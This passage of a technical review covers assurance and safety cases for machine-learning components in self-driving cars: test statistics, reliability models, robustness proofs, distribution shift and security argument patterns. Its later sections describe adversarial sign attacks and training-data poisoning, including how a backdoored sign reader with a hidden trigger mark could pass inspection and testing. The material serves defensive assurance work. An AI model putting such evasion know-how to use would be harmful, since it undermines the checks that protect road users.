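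The second pattern is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. The paper justifies the second pattern by saying that SimLingo has to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points. That is mostly a concern about performance, but refusing an instruction can also be a hazard. For example, a passenger who shouts "stop" may have seen a child the camera missed. RAISE gives safe events no risk rating, so the analysis has no natural place to record how bad it would be to refuse that instruction.

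AMLAS developers plan their evidence before training, whereas RAISE breaks claims down until they are small enough to support and then searches the existing system's documents for evidence for each one. This is understandable when someone else has already trained the model, but a claim may turn out to have no evidence. The RAISE patterns divide the argument by driving situation, so claims about training data and labels would still have to come from something like AMLAS.

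The SimLingo case is partial. One of its context boxes limits it to CARLA, a driving simulator, so its top claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe doesn't extend to real roads. The researchers leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work. Ambiguous instructions will be hard to put off for long, because even "go round him", said behind a cyclist on a narrow road, could mean to pass now or to wait until there is room.

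## What tests and proofs can show about learned behaviour

Arguments about learned components rely on test reports and proofs, whether the component recognises stop signs or handles passengers' instructions. Nobody can test every image a car's cameras will capture, so an assessor has to judge how far evidence about some inputs supports a claim about the rest.

### Counting tests without failures

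Suppose the sign reader has a true failure rate of p, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or worse with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough tests that a reader this bad would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 the right-hand side is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 tests.

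| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a given limit takes roughly 3 divided by that limit in failure-free tests. For a limit of 1%, that means 299 tests, or 473 if one of them fails. Shahbeigi and colleagues set a lane-keeping requirement of a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, which would take about 300 million failure-free hours to demonstrate. That is equivalent to 1,000 cars driving day and night for 34 years, with no change to the software.

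The 95% means that a reader with a 1% failure rate would rarely pass the test. It does not mean that this reader has a 95% probability of being good. To state that probability, the assessor has to start from a prior belief. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and then assume the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

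For example, an assessor might think, from the quality of the development work, that there is a 50% chance the reader fails no more than once in 1,000 images. In the worst case that fits this belief, the reader fails exactly once in 1,000 if it meets the goal, and just over once in 100 if it doesn't. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is within 1% is

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

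where θ is the prior confidence (0.5), g is the goal (0.001) and b is the limit (0.01). Reaching 95% takes 326 clean tests. If the prior confidence is only 10%, it takes 569, and if it is 90%, it takes 83. Evidence about how the developers worked, such as the AMLAS development log, can therefore replace some testing, but only as far as the assessor can defend the value of θ.

### Ten seconds of video

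A camera that takes 30 frames a second delivers 299 frames in about ten seconds. A ten-second drive still would not justify accepting a stop-sign detector, because consecutive frames aren't independent.

At about 180 frames per stop sign, 299 frames cover one sign and part of a second. The earlier detector, which misses every frame of one sign in twenty, passes whenever it detects both signs, which happens 90% of the time. If its 5% of missed frames were independent of each other, it would pass about once in 4.6 million attempts.

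Salako and Zhao model milder dependence with a chain in which each result affects the next. If p is the overall failure rate and q is the chance that another failure follows a failure, then a failure follows a success with probability p(1 − q)/(1 − p). The chance of n clean tests becomes

(1 − p) × [1 − p(1 − q)/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

With p at 1% and q at 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the tester needs 2,956 clean tests instead of 299. With q at 0.99, the runs average 100 frames, a little over three seconds of video, and the tester needs about 29,600.

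Failures cluster for several reasons. A car can drive into conditions that its software handles badly and stay in them for a while. One failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and so cause the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) notes that independence is more plausible for something like an emergency shutdown system, which acts rarely and resets in between. The same paper warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

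Salako and Zhao also found that a perfect record can sometimes give less confidence than a record with a few failures. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 tests should have failed by test 10,000. If it hasn't, the assessor has more reason to suspect that its failures come in rare, long runs and that testing has not reached one yet. A few isolated failures would be evidence against such runs.

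The obvious fix is to count signs instead of frames, so that 299 tests without a failure means 299 different signs. Even then, signs that the car drives past on one foggy afternoon are not independent tests, because the same fog affects them all.

### Weighting failures by use

The count of 299 also assumes that each kind of image is as common in the test set as on the road. AMLAS verification data break this assumption because the verification team deliberately over-represents hard cases. Such data are good for finding faults, but the detector's error rate on them isn't its failure rate in use.

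Reliability engineers call the probability distribution of inputs in use the operational profile. Zhao is also one of the authors of a reliability model for classifiers that relies on it. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong. The model has four steps:

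1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. Each cell must be small enough that all the inputs in it have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often an input from each cell occurs in use. The method, kernel density estimation, puts a small smooth bump on every recorded input and adds the bumps up.
3. Estimate how often the classifier fails in each cell, by trying random inputs from that cell.
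4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

In symbols, if Opᵢ is the probability of cell i in use and λᵢ is the failure rate there, the overall failure rate is

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

A sign reader with only three cells might look like this (real cells are far smaller):

| Cell | Share of use | Failure rate in the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
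| Rain | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Fog at night | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.0038 |

Fog at night accounts for 1% of the driving but more than half of the failures. A plain average of the three failure rates would be 7%, but it would treat the three conditions as equally common.

Dong and colleagues' running example has points on a unit square, each with one of two labels. They used the closest points with different labels to set a cell width of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They estimated a failure rate of 0.49%.

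The same classifier got 1.80% of its test points wrong. If those points follow the operational profile, as the model's data are assumed to, the test error is a fair estimate of the same quantity, and the two estimates shouldn't differ by a factor of almost four. Dong and colleagues see the gap as a sign that the classifier is robust. A less favourable explanation is that most small cells contain no labelled point. For an empty cell, their method takes the classifier's majority answer as the correct label, so a cell where the classifier is always wrong counts as error-free. The results on two more synthetic data sets fit this explanation. The test error was 8.0% and the estimate 0.83% where data were sparse, compared with 0.79% and 0.52% where data were dense.

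The upper confidence limits also seem to contain a mistake. The formula adds a multiple of the square root of the variance to the mean, but the printed limit for the running example, 0.4899%, comes from adding the same multiple of the printed variance. Using the square root would give about 0.88%. Either the variance column actually contains standard deviations, or the limits are much too low.

Images need a further compromise. Even if each of the 196,608 numbers in a small colour picture could take only two values, there would be 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use another neural network to compress the pictures to 8 or 16 numbers, and estimate the operational profile in that compressed form. They test the classifier only in small regions around a sample of the collected pictures, and give no weight to anything unlike those pictures.

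The experiments used classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Each classifier had an ordinary version and an adversarially trained version, which was trained on images altered to cause mistakes.

| Classifier | Test error | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Photographs, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
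| Photographs, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The ordinary photograph classifier has the lower test error, but the other one does better under the reliability model. Which is better in use depends on the camera, because the model's rates were estimated by adding random noise to every pixel. The 31.5% estimate is mostly irrelevant unless the camera produces similar noise, in which case the ordinary classifier is very poor.

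Dong and colleagues set out seven assumptions:

- Inputs with different correct labels are some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance.
- The data follow the operational profile.
- All inputs in a small enough cell have the same correct label.
- In every cell, the classifier does better than guessing.
- Inputs are spread evenly within a cell.
- The estimates for different cells are independent.
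- For images, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of regions, so the errors in the other estimates are negligible.

The argument template presents the modelling assumptions as side-claims that somebody must justify. These side-claims are probably the most useful part of the work for a safety case, because an assessor can reject one assumption without following the rest of the mathematics. For video, the template counts only the frame in which an object first appears. It covers only classification and leaves claims about position, timing and tracking undeveloped.

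In one case study, adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate of a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and tanks. In another, with a real wheeled robot that reads five kinds of sign, it cut average precision on one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the system less reliable overall. In a third study, of a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, the model's estimate agreed with 100,000 random samples. This agreement is good evidence that the calculation works, but weaker evidence that the assumptions describe real patients.

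### Proofs around a sample

Formal verification can settle a question about infinitely many inputs at once. The question is usually whether a network h is locally robust. Given a sample image x₀ with the correct label y, and a radius ε, h is locally robust if it gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε.

h(x) = y for every x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε in each pixel

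Here is a network small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, calculates

s = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and reports a stop sign if s is above zero. For the sample (0.6, 0.4), s is 0.8. Now let each input move by up to 0.1. The first term stays between 0.5 and 1.1 and the second between 0 and 0.2, so s is at least 0.3 and the answer can't change.

With a radius of 0.2, the first term can fall to 0.2 and the second can rise to 0.4, so this method guarantees only that s is at least −0.2. The proof fails even though the property holds, because the two extremes never occur together. It succeeds if the problem is split into two cases. Where x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, the second term is zero and s is at least 0.2. Where the sum is more than 1, s simplifies to x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, which is also at least 0.2. Practical verifiers combine bounds and splits in much the same way, but with tighter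 bounds. A network may need a split for each of thousands of neurons, and each split can double the work.

The proof covers only the region around x₀. It is also useful only if the network labels x₀ correctly, since a network that answers "dog" to every input is perfectly robust. The regions are usually tiny. A common radius is 1/255, or one step of pixel brightness, and two successive video frames of the same sign will almost certainly differ by more than that in at least one pixel.

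A tester can get more out of such proofs by treating each one as a test. If a verifier succeeds on 299 independent images from the road, the tester can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at least 99% of images from that road. A proof for each image shows more than a correct output does, but the inference to unseen images is still statistical.

Pixel-by-pixel changes also have little to do with weather. The fog test in AMLAS is more meaningful because its ε measures the thickness of fog. Paterson and colleagues explain that DeepCert can prove that fog thinner than some ε will not cause any sample in the verification set to be misclassified.

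In the illustrative plot by Paterson and colleagues, the detector breaks its requirement when the fog level exceeds 0.5. That requirement concerns average precision over the whole verification set, and the average falls as the fog thickens, so the detector may miss some signs well before 0.5. Signs outside the set are untested. A proof about classification doesn't cover the position of the box, for which they propose a separate method. A result for fog alone doesn't extend to fog with glare.

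### How far verification now scales

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Eleven took part in 2026, and a tool called α,β-CROWN came first (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

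The largest network described is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its problems allow a change to one pixel and others a change to all 150,528 input values, so network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Vision transformers, a more recent design, are harder to verify. The team that contributed them cut them down to two or three layers, and these reduced versions classify only about 60% of small photographs correctly. The competition also includes a simplified version of YOLO, the kind of detector in the AMLAS example. The traffic-sign problems use three networks with about one or two million parameters each, and test three images per network at five radii. These 45 problems are allowed up to eight minutes each, which fills the competition's six-hour limit.

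The competition also had to tighten its rules on rounding. Verifiers often reason about exact numbers, but computers round. The old rules allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could produce a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now check counterexamples against the exact input limits, in a fixed software environment. A safety case has a larger version of this problem if the car stores the network's weights at lower precision, because the proof was about a different network.

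Developers can also design a network so that it is easy to verify. If no output score can change by more than L times the change in the input, and the top score leads the next by m, then no input change smaller than m/(2L) can alter the answer. Checking this takes hardly more work than running the network. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends such designs to billions of parameters. However, designing networks this way makes them less accurate. On a standard set of small images, one of the earlier models in the paper's comparison classified 41.2% correctly and could guarantee 29.0% against input changes up to the smallest size tested and 12.1% up to the largest. *LipNeXt* improves on earlier results, but these figures are still very low for a safety argument.

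### From the network to the car

A car can crash even when its neural network makes no errors, and it can sometimes tolerate the errors the network does make. *Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks* (Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020) therefore offers two patterns for claims about the whole system. In both, the top claim rests on a claim about a mathematical model of the system and a claim that the model is accurate.

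The modular pattern separates the network from the rest of the system. The engineer assumes that the network has some property, shows that the machine is safe if it does, and then shows that the network has the property. For example, suppose a car with automatic emergency braking approaches a stationary car. Within 30 metres it can rely on radar, but beyond that it has only a camera and a network. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs more than 30 metres to stop from any speed above about 46 mph, so at motorway speed stopping in time depends on the network.

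If the engineer assumes that the network never misclassifies the stationary car, they can use existing tools for ordinary control systems to search for collisions. The evidence for that assumption is much weaker. To test it, a tool replaces the network with a simple function of the other car's position, searches for positions where the function errs, and tries the corresponding images on the real network. Kaur and colleagues include the claim that this search would catch all of the network's mistakes but leave it undeveloped, so finding no counterexample doesn't prove the assumption.

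Assuming that a camera network never misses the car is also a poor choice, because almost any camera network will break that assumption. A tolerance would be easier to support, such as never missing the car for more than some number of consecutive frames. This would resemble the 143-frame limit in the lane-keeping study, and the engineer could work out whether the car still stops in time.

In the holistic pattern, the engineer analyses the network and the machine together and makes no separate claim about the network. The example is a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers along a corridor using a laser scanner. Its network is small enough for a verifier called Verisig to check the network, the equations of motion and a model of the scanner as one system. The claim is that the car never touches the walls when it starts from any of a given set of positions.

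This avoids having to define a "correct" steering command. But the model assumes a noiseless scanner in a corridor of known shape, and a glass door or a shiny floor could invalidate it. For a camera on a public road, the engineer would need a model of everything the camera might see. Kaur and colleagues name the accuracy of such models as a main challenge and describe both studies as illustrations that don't show the cars to be safe.

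### When the inputs change

All of this evidence is weaker if the inputs in use differ from those in the tests, which is a problem researchers call distribution shift. For example, one traffic-sign network in the verification competition was trained on German signs and also tested on Belgian and Chinese ones, using only the kinds of sign that the countries share. It classified 96.5% of the German signs correctly, 88.2% of the Belgian and 81.5% of the Chinese. Its error rate was therefore more than three times as high on Belgian signs as on German ones, and about five times as high on Chinese signs.

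In the reliability model, a shift can change the weights or add new cells. If somebody notices that the weights have changed, the engineer can recalculate the overall failure rate without new tests. In the three-cell example, if fog at night rises from 1% to 5% of the driving, at the expense of clear days, the rate triples from 0.38% to about 1.2%. New cells are worse because the engineer has no failure rate for them to put into the formula. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the conditions of use are part of the claim, so extending a claim to new conditions requires new evidence.

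In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) distinguish between hazards from expected performance and hazards from unexpected performance, such as those that follow a shift. They say developers can largely prevent the first kind before deployment, but they expect engineers to handle the second kind more through detection and recovery while the system runs. They also point out that accurate outputs can be dangerous. A higher accuracy score would not remove the hazard if, for example, a drone learned to avoid collisions by banking left. This works unless the drone meets an aircraft head-on whose pilot follows the rules of the air and banks right, into the drone's path.

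Monitors can detect some shifts. *SEVI* (2026), a paper on safe learning for robots, measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features. The measure, Mahalanobis distance, is like the number of standard deviations from the average, but in many dimensions. In a task with a USB cable, ordinary runs averaged about 1.2. Adding distracting objects or varying the cable raised the distance above 8.5. An alarm threshold between those values would be easy to choose, at least for these changes. The alarm would show only that an input is unfamiliar. The robot's answer could still be right, and it can also be wrong about something familiar.

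### Claims without direct evidence

An honest case for the sign reader would still have to mark several claims about unseen inputs as assumptions or undeveloped goals:

- *Next year's roads will produce inputs like this year's.* Test data are always from the past. Records from earlier years can show how quickly the roads have been changing, but that is evidence about the trend and not about the new inputs.
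- *The reader is right in conditions for which nobody has a labelled image.* Without a label, a tester can't count an error and a verifier can't state what to prove.
- *The reader behaves well between the verified regions.* Two proofs about similar photographs of one sign don't rule out a failure on a third photograph that lies between them.
- *Simulated fog, noise and sensors fail the network in the same ways as real ones.* Comparisons on real images can support this for the conditions that someone has photographed, and the simulation is most useful for the others.
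- *The monitor will notice kinds of input that nobody anticipated.* Engineers can only test a monitor on shifts that they have thought of creating or have already met.

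## Security argument patterns for trained neural networks

The test statistics for the sign reader are valid only if its inputs come from ordinary use, but an attacker chooses the inputs. In the three-cell example, the reader failed on 0.38% of images overall and on 20% of images taken in fog at night. An attacker can raise the failure rate to 20% by waiting for a foggy night. An attacker who also has a copy of the model can try out alterations to a sign in advance until one works, and the failure rate on that sign is then close to 100%. A tester could not have predicted this from the 0.38% rate, even if it was measured correctly.

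Attackers can also repeat an attack that works. A random fault that affects one image in a million rarely occurs on any car, but an attacker who finds that image can show it to every car that runs the same model.

Proofs carry over to security arguments better than statistics do, because a proof that a network is locally robust holds regardless of who changes the image or why. But attackers have no reason to stay inside the proved region. A sticker on a sign, for example, can fall outside it because it changes a few pixels a lot.

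Learned components are also open to attacks that have no close equivalent in ordinary software. An adversarial input is one that an attacker chooses to make the model fail. *AI Security Assurance* (Shukla, Wen and Katt, 2025) gives the example of a subtle change to a picture of a stop sign that makes a classifier report a yield sign. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves.

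### The usual shape of a security case

Security engineers adopted assurance cases from safety engineering. CESG, then the British government's technical authority for information assurance, commissioned a report from the University of York on the motivation for security cases and the state of the art, and presented it in a set of slides, *Security Assurance Cases* (2011). Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2020), in *Security Assurance Cases*, reviewed 51 papers on the subject, including the York report. They credit the report with discussing how safety and security differ in theory and in practice, and with arguing that a security case helps evaluators concentrate on the critical parts of a system.

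A typical case looks like this as a pattern:

- G1: {system} is acceptably secure.
- C1: {assets}, the things an attacker might want to steal, change or disable.
- C2: {attackers} and what they are able to do.
- A1: The threat analysis found all relevant threats.
- S1: Argue over each threat in turn.
- G2: {system} is protected against {threat}. *(One copy for each threat.)*
- Beneath G2: {test report}, {code review} or {analysis}.

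In the review by Mohamad and colleagues, eight papers divided the top claim by the results of a threat, vulnerability, asset or risk analysis, which was the most common method. Others divided it by requirement or by security property, such as confidentiality. Test results were the most common kind of evidence, but five of the 16 approaches for building a complete case included no example of evidence.

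In *A Sample Security Assurance Case Pattern*, Wheeler (2018) generalised a finished case for BadgeApp, a real web application, into a pattern. The top claim is that the system is "adequately secure against moderate threats". One branch covers the security requirements: confidentiality, integrity, availability, access control, and the assets and attackers the developers have identified. The other covers security in each software life-cycle process, from design to maintenance. Wheeler explains that security is a negative property, a claim that the system *never* does something, so showing that it behaves well in one situation isn't enough.

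BadgeApp's assurance case shows how ordinary software can meet this difficulty. One claim is that only a user and the administrators can see the user's email address. The supporting text lists the four places where the program could leak an address, including outgoing mail and the password-reset page, and explains why each is safe. It names automated tests for several of them. It also gives a command that readers can use to search the code for places missing from the list.

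None of the sign reader's weights is labelled "stop sign", so an assessor can't search for the ones involved. The assessor therefore can't reduce the claim "never mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed limit" to four places where the mistake could happen.

Wheeler's pattern has the advantage of being based on a real system, BadgeApp. But it was derived from that system alone, so its fit there doesn't test whether it would help anyone else. Most of the work that Mohamad and colleagues reviewed had no stronger support. Researchers had tried out their ideas in 36 of the 51 papers, using illustrations in a research setting in 21, case studies in 11, experiments in three and an observation in one. People other than the papers' authors carried out the validation in only five. None of the 51 papers reported a failed trial, which may mean that failures go unpublished.

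### Has anyone found all the threats?

The weak step in the argument is assumption A1, which Mohamad and colleagues use as their example of an assumption in a security case. They found that the approaches they reviewed did not discuss whether an argument covers all the relevant security claims.

The infusion pump's safety case had a similar assumption about hazards. The assumption is riskier in security because attackers, unlike accidental hazards such as air bubbles, exploit what the developers missed, and each threat that the developers counter makes the missing ones more attractive.

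An assessor can roughly test the assumption that a threat list is complete by having two teams list the threats separately. Suppose team A finds 20, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's threats, so perhaps it finds half of all threats, which would make the total about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all threats are equally easy to find, and neither is likely. If both teams start from the same published catalogue, their lists will overlap more and both will miss whatever the catalogue leaves out, so the true number of missing threats is probably higher.

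Wheeler's pattern has a branch for common implementation errors, but Wheeler concedes that no list of them can cover everything. The pattern therefore also includes hardening, which limits the damage a defect can do, and ways to detect an attack and recover from it. The equivalent for a self-driving car might be a map of known junctions, so that the car slows down at a mapped stop sign even if the camera misreads it. This would help against attacks that nobody had listed, provided that the same attacker couldn't also alter the map.

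### Two patterns for neural networks

Zeroual, Hamid and colleagues (2023), in *Security Argument patterns for Deep Neural Network Development*, proposed patterns specifically for trained networks. Zeroual (2024), in *Assurer la sécurité de l'architecture logicielle en utilisant des modèles d'argumentation*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Toulouse, describes two of them in full. One covers the development of the network:

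| Node | Content | What is beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | The network's development satisfies its security requirements | S0 |
| C0, C1 | Descriptions of the network and of the system around it | |
| A0 | The developers have elicited all the security requirements | |
| S0 | Argue over the stages of development | G1, G2 |
| G1 | The data stage satisfies the security requirements | Nothing (undeveloped) |
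| G2 | The model stage satisfies the security requirements | S1 |
| C2 | List of the security requirements | |
| S1 | Argue over the activities in the model stage, which C3 describes | G3, G4, G5 |
| G3 | The chosen architecture is appropriate for the requirements | Nothing yet |
| G4 | The training is appropriate for the requirements | Nothing yet |
| G5 | The trained network satisfies the requirements | S2 |
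| S2 | Argue over each requirement | G6.X |
| G6.X | The trained network satisfies requirement X | The companion pattern |

The companion pattern continues the argument from G6.X, and context node C4.X contains the requirement. Under strategy S3, the author must use testing, formal verification or both, and J0 justifies the choice.

The testing claim, G7.X, is that test data show the requirement is satisfied. C6.X describes the data, and Sn0.X is the test report. The formal claim is G8.X, and C5.X specifies the method. Strategy S4 divides G8.X into two claims. G9.X is that the formal property (C7.X) correctly translates the requirement, and the evidence for it is agreement among experts (Sn1.X). G10.X is that the formal model has this property, and the evidence for it is the verification results (Sn2.X).

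These patterns divide the argument by stage and then by requirement. They address threats only through the list of requirements, so A0 has the same weakness as the assumption that all threats are known. However, Zeroual suggests replacing A0 with a link to a supporting argument if one exists.

The testing branch has a different problem. Zeroual describes the test data in C6.X as a sufficient range of inputs that represent the operating environment and played no part in training. This describes a safety test well, but an author who followed it literally for adversarial inputs would test the sign reader on ordinary stop signs and report that it resists attack. For this requirement, the data should come from people who are trying hard to fool the sign reader, and the report should state how much time and access they had. Even if they fail, that shows only that those people couldn't fool it.

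The undeveloped claims G1, G3 and G4 also matter more than they might seem to. They would be almost redundant if anyone could fully establish G5, the claim that the trained network satisfies its security requirements. The pattern includes them because evidence about how people built the network has to make up for what tests can't show. Because these three claims have no support beneath them, G0 rests mainly on the tests and proofs under G6.X.

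Zeroual limits the thesis to classifiers of tabular data, whose inputs are a fixed set of features. A sign reader takes images, so applying the patterns to it goes beyond the scope of the thesis. The structure carries over easily enough, but the formal branch is much harder to support with evidence, because a verifier has to handle thousands of pixels instead of a few features.

### What the thesis adds

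The thesis extends the patterns from a network to a whole system with an ML component, using a template that joins several argument patterns and adapts them to one technology. The template assumes a reference architecture of seven components, including the raw data, the data set, the training process and the ML component. Its top claim is that the architecture is secure to a stated evaluation assurance level. These levels are grades in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security.

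Part of the threat list comes from STRIDE, a mnemonic for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For each component, the list has the first five of these and adds three threats specific to machine learning:

- model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by observing its answers;
- data extraction, in which an attacker recovers data through the model;
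- adversarial examples.

The template's list of threats omits elevation of privilege and data poisoning, so the assumption that the list is complete is false. The general entry for tampering could cover an intruder who changes labels in the developers' data store. It doesn't obviously cover someone who puts misleading photographs on a public website for the developers to collect, because that person never touches the developers' system. Data poisoning is a well-known threat, and Shukla and colleagues name it in their opening paragraph.

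Zeroual explains that the catalogue's STRIDE pattern doesn't suit machine learning because some of the threats fall outside STRIDE. The template therefore replaces the *goal* that the developers have identified all the security requirements with an *assumption* that they have. Because an assumption, unlike a goal, doesn't need evidence, the author can complete the argument without noticing that a requirement is missing, even though these are the systems whose threats people understand least.

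Beneath the top claim, the template separates ordinary security requirements from those specific to machine learning. Formal verification must support the ordinary requirements. For the machine-learning requirements, the author chooses among formal verification, testing and monitoring. Monitoring is new compared with the 2023 patterns. But each of the three links has a minimum of zero, so the template, read literally, allows an author to choose none of them and leave the claim unsupported.

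Zeroual applies the template to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, with six security requirements. The case uses a theorem prover for four of the requirements. The fifth is that attackers must not be able to give the drone's planning component false inputs that lead to wrong paths, and the case supports it with interval analysis. The sixth is protection against model extraction, for which the case relies on a monitor for suspicious queries.

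Interval analysis, which works like the hand calculation for the two-input network, can show that inputs within given ranges never produce a forbidden output. But an attacker who forges the GPS signal can supply a completely different position. The network may then give correct advice for that false position, and the drone could still hit something. The case has a separate authenticity requirement that mentions GPS spoofing, but no link makes the fifth requirement depend on it. The node to challenge is the claim that the formal property is the appropriate version of the requirement. Its only support is a report by experts.

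The published case doesn't contain that report. Its evidence entries are placeholder file paths, such as one ending in "Artifact/Experts". The entry for the interval analysis results points instead to the formal specification that the analysis was supposed to check.

The ACAS Xu architecture also has sensors, a processor, a planning component and actuators, but it omits the data set and training process that the reference architecture includes. The assurance case therefore does not address poisoning. The example shows that software can fill in a template and produce a long, orderly argument. It is not yet known whether the patterns and templates help anyone judge a system, and Zeroual lists a systematic evaluation of their effectiveness, relevance and usability as future work.

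### Arguing about poisoned road signs

An argument about data poisoning fits naturally under G1, the undeveloped claim about data. Carleton University's *New Publication* (2023) announces a collection of security patterns by doctoral student Xinrui Zhang for protecting training data from known threats during collection, storage and preparation. Someone writing an assurance case could use these patterns to choose protective measures, but would still have to argue that the measures were sufficient.

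Suppose a company trains a sign reader on 50,000 images. Its own camera cars took 40,000 of them, and 10,000 come from a public collection. A contractor supplies the labels. The threat is that somebody plants misleading examples so that the finished reader misreads stop signs that carry a particular mark. The argument might go like this:

- D1: The risk that tampering with the training data makes the reader misread a sign is acceptably low.
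- Context: The possible attackers are outsiders who can add to the public collection, the contractor's staff and the company's own staff.
- Strategy: Argue over where the data came from, who could change them, and what checks would reveal.
- D2 (origin): The company knows the source of every image and label, and has reason to trust it. *Evidence: a register of sources, contracts.*
- D3 (access): Only named people can change the stored data, and every change leaves a record. *Evidence: tests of the access controls, the change log, file fingerprints.*
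- D4 (checks on the data): Inspection before training would find harmful tampering. *Evidence: a second labelling of a sample.*
- D5 (checks on the model): The trained reader shows no effects of tampering. *Evidence: tests on marked signs, comparison with a reader trained only on the company's own images.*

The second half of D2 is much harder to support than the first. The company can record that an image came from the public collection, but anyone can add to that collection. It could leave those 10,000 images out, but it would then have fewer examples of rare signs. Origin also includes any network that the developers start from. If this company started from a truck's network, as in the AMLAS example, its register would need to cover that network's training data, which the truck's maker may not want to share.

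For D3, the company can compute a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, on the day the file arrives and again just before training. If the fingerprints match, nobody has changed the images in between. This check won't detect images that were already misleading when they arrived. Different people should control the images and the list of fingerprints, because a match proves little if one employee can edit both.

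D4 sounds like the random check of labels in AMLAS, but the numbers are less comfortable when someone is hiding the errors. Suppose an attacker has planted 50 images, which is one in a thousand. A reviewer who checks 1,000 images at random has a 2% chance of picking any given planted image. The chance of picking at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

To raise this to 95%, the reviewer would have to check about 2,900 images. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises a planted image on sight. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the check of 1,000 images succeeds about 40% of the time. Concentrating on the 10,000 public images would help against outsiders, whose planted images would all be among them, but not against a dishonest labeller who worked on the other 40,000. Whether 50 images are enough to do harm depends on the network and the training method, so the company would need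 its own experiments to decide how many planted images the check has to catch.

The tests under D5 can miss a poisoned reader. It may score as well as a clean one on ordinary signs, because the attacker wants it to pass. The poisoning shows only on signs with the mark, and the testers don't know what the mark is. Comparing the reader with the one trained on the company's own images can miss the poisoning too, since the two may agree on everything except marked signs. They would agree on marked signs as well if the attacker had poisoned the company's own images.

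The argument is strongest against an intruder who alters stored files, and weakest against an insider or against a patient outsider whose images look genuine. The company could reduce the remaining risk with safeguards outside the model, such as the map of junctions. Evidence for those safeguards would be about the car, so it would belong in an argument that covers the whole system.

### Frameworks and the UK code

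Shukla and colleagues offer a framework rather than an argument pattern for AI security assurance. An organisation using it writes a profile of its system that covers security objectives, ethical requirements, stakeholders' expectations and a risk assessment. It then sets targets, chooses what to evaluate, applies methods such as threat modelling, adversarial testing and audits, and calculates metrics. The result is an assurance level, from basic to high.

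The framework's breadth would be useful to the sign-reader company. Because it covers data pipelines as well as models, it would probably prompt someone to think about poisoning, which the threat list in the Toulouse template might not. But it has no rule for getting from the findings to an assurance level, so it is unclear whether assurance is high when the access controls pass every test and the inspection of images had a 64% chance of finding anything. In the argument about D1, an assessor can see that the inspection supports D4 and that good access controls don't make up for a weak inspection if the images were bad on arrival, which a single assurance level could hide.

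Shukla and colleagues call their framework conceptual and say that its real-world applicability still needs to be validated. They plan case studies and trials with industry. They adapted the framework from their earlier one for cyber-physical and IT systems, but that is not evidence that it works for learned components.

The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. Developers who follow it assess threats, keep track of their assets, secure their supply chain, test their systems and monitor them in use. They also document where they obtained public training data, partly because poisoning is likely to be discovered only after training, if at all.

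That documentation is roughly the register of sources under D2, so following the code would give the company some of the evidence it needs. An assessor could check fairly easily whether the register exists. But complying with the code doesn't show that images from a documented source are safe to train on. A company could comply fully and still train on a poisoned public collection.

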